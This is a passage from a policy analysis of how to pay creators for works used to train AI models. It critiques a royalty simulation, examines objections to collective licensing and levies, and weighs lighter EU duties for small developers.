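| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | 84.6 | 97% |
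| Free use, no opt-out | 79.8 | 0% |
| Free use with opt-out, as in the EU now | 73.9 | 0% |

Opt-out ranks last because it takes works away from developers without paying anyone to make new ones. Biga (2026) views it much more favorably in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded. Biga calls the EU's opt-out balanced as long as owners express refusals in a standard, machine-readable form, but agrees that free use without opt-outs would bring larger economic gains.

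The royalty estimates are doubtful. Peukert calls the best royalty "modest", but in the simulation it is about half of AI firms' revenue. Developers could pay that only by roughly doubling their prices. In the model, this reduces use by about 1%, because the model assumes that people value AI at more than forty times what they pay for it. The model also leaves out the cost of computing.

The licensing market does badly in the simulation because its royalty is 97% of sales, whereas OpenAI's known licences come to about 1.3% of its 2025 revenue. The simulation therefore shows only that a licensing market with such high royalties would be worse than a regulated one, which is unsurprising.

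The royalty is so high partly because the industry was small when Peukert measured it. He put American AI revenue at about $2.25 billion, while creators in his simulation need roughly $2.4 billion, including administration costs. That $2.4 billion would be less than 4% of the $68 billion a year that Anthropic alone was earning worldwide at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

Peukert also tests what happens if the regulator sets the wrong royalty rate, and advises erring upwards. A rate slightly too high does little harm because the loss grows with the square of the error, while a rate too low does more because each missing dollar means fewer new works. If administration is expensive or competition between AI firms is weak, the best rate falls, possibly to zero.

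That last condition limits what the study can show about entry. Peukert sets competition at 0.988 on a scale where 1 is perfect competition, so the simulation assumes a highly competitive industry, even though a data rule might itself increase or reduce competition. The simulation also doesn't track the number of firms, so it can't distinguish a royalty that drives out half of them from one that drives out none.

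The case for paying creators also depends heavily on evidence from photographers at Unsplash. If novelists and reporters kept working as before, there would be no shortfall in new work for payment to correct, and free use would be the better policy under the model.

### Is collective licensing workable?

Under both a statutory licence and a levy, someone has to divide the money. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, set out objections to collective licensing for AI in the journal *PNAS* in 2026. Another critic, Sag, stresses that a radio station can list the songs it played, but nobody can reliably say which works influenced a chatbot's answer. A collecting society for AI would therefore have to divide the money some other way, and Sag expects most of it to go to large copyright owners who already have deals. He compares the result to a tax, or to the sale of indulgences.

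Owners would also receive very little for each work. If Anthropic paid 1.5% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace, the fund would receive about $1 billion a year. Spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, that is $68 per million tokens, or about $7 for a book. A web page of 1,000 tokens would earn about 7 cents, which is less than it would cost to find the page's owner.

A statutory licence must also comply with international treaties, which allow exceptions to copyright only in special cases that don't unreasonably harm owners. Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that a licence narrow enough to meet these conditions would leave developers exposed to infringement claims when a model repeats a passage it has memorised, while one broad enough to protect them would probably breach the treaties.

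Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, use the history of collecting societies to defend voluntary collective licences. Composers formed the first societies in the nineteenth century because they couldn't negotiate with everyone who performed their music. Societies later licensed radio, photocopying and streaming, each of which had seemed to involve too many works and users for licensing to work. Gervais and Finlay argue that when licensing is too expensive, people either give up legitimate uses of a work or copy it without paying.

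Gervais and Finlay's paper doesn't mention Samuelson, so it answers the general objection rather than her version. Its publisher, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells the kind of licence the paper recommends. Gervais and Finlay concede that collecting societies would need new databases and methods to track how AI uses works.

Their best example for Sag's problem, which they mention only in passing, is the levy some countries charge on blank discs and phones to pay for private copying of music. Nobody can know which songs each buyer copies, but these schemes work without tracing individual copies, if roughly fair payment is acceptable. Sag could fairly reply that this is a tax, as he said.

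How the fund collects its money matters much more to a newcomer than how it distributes that money. If the fund paid the wrong novelists, it would be unfair to those who should have been paid, but a start-up would still pay the same levy.

### Lower duties for small developers

Current law gives small firms very little relief. Under Europe's text and data mining exception, a start-up must honour the same opt-outs as Google. Research organisations can mine data for scientific purposes without honouring them, but a company can't use that rule to build a commercial model.

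The AI Act is slightly more lenient toward smaller developers. In the public summary of its training data, a large developer must list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content. A small or medium-sized developer must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This reduces paperwork somewhat but doesn't lower the cost of data. Developers who release their models as open source are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

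The proposed schemes would do more for developers with little or no revenue. Open Future's proposal would exempt research and open-source releases and charge only when someone sells access to the model. Peukert would let non-commercial researchers use everything for free, with a levy due later if their work led to a product. A simple revenue threshold would also be cheap, since exempting the first $100 million of each developer's European revenue from a 1.5% levy would cost the fund at most $1.5 million per firm.
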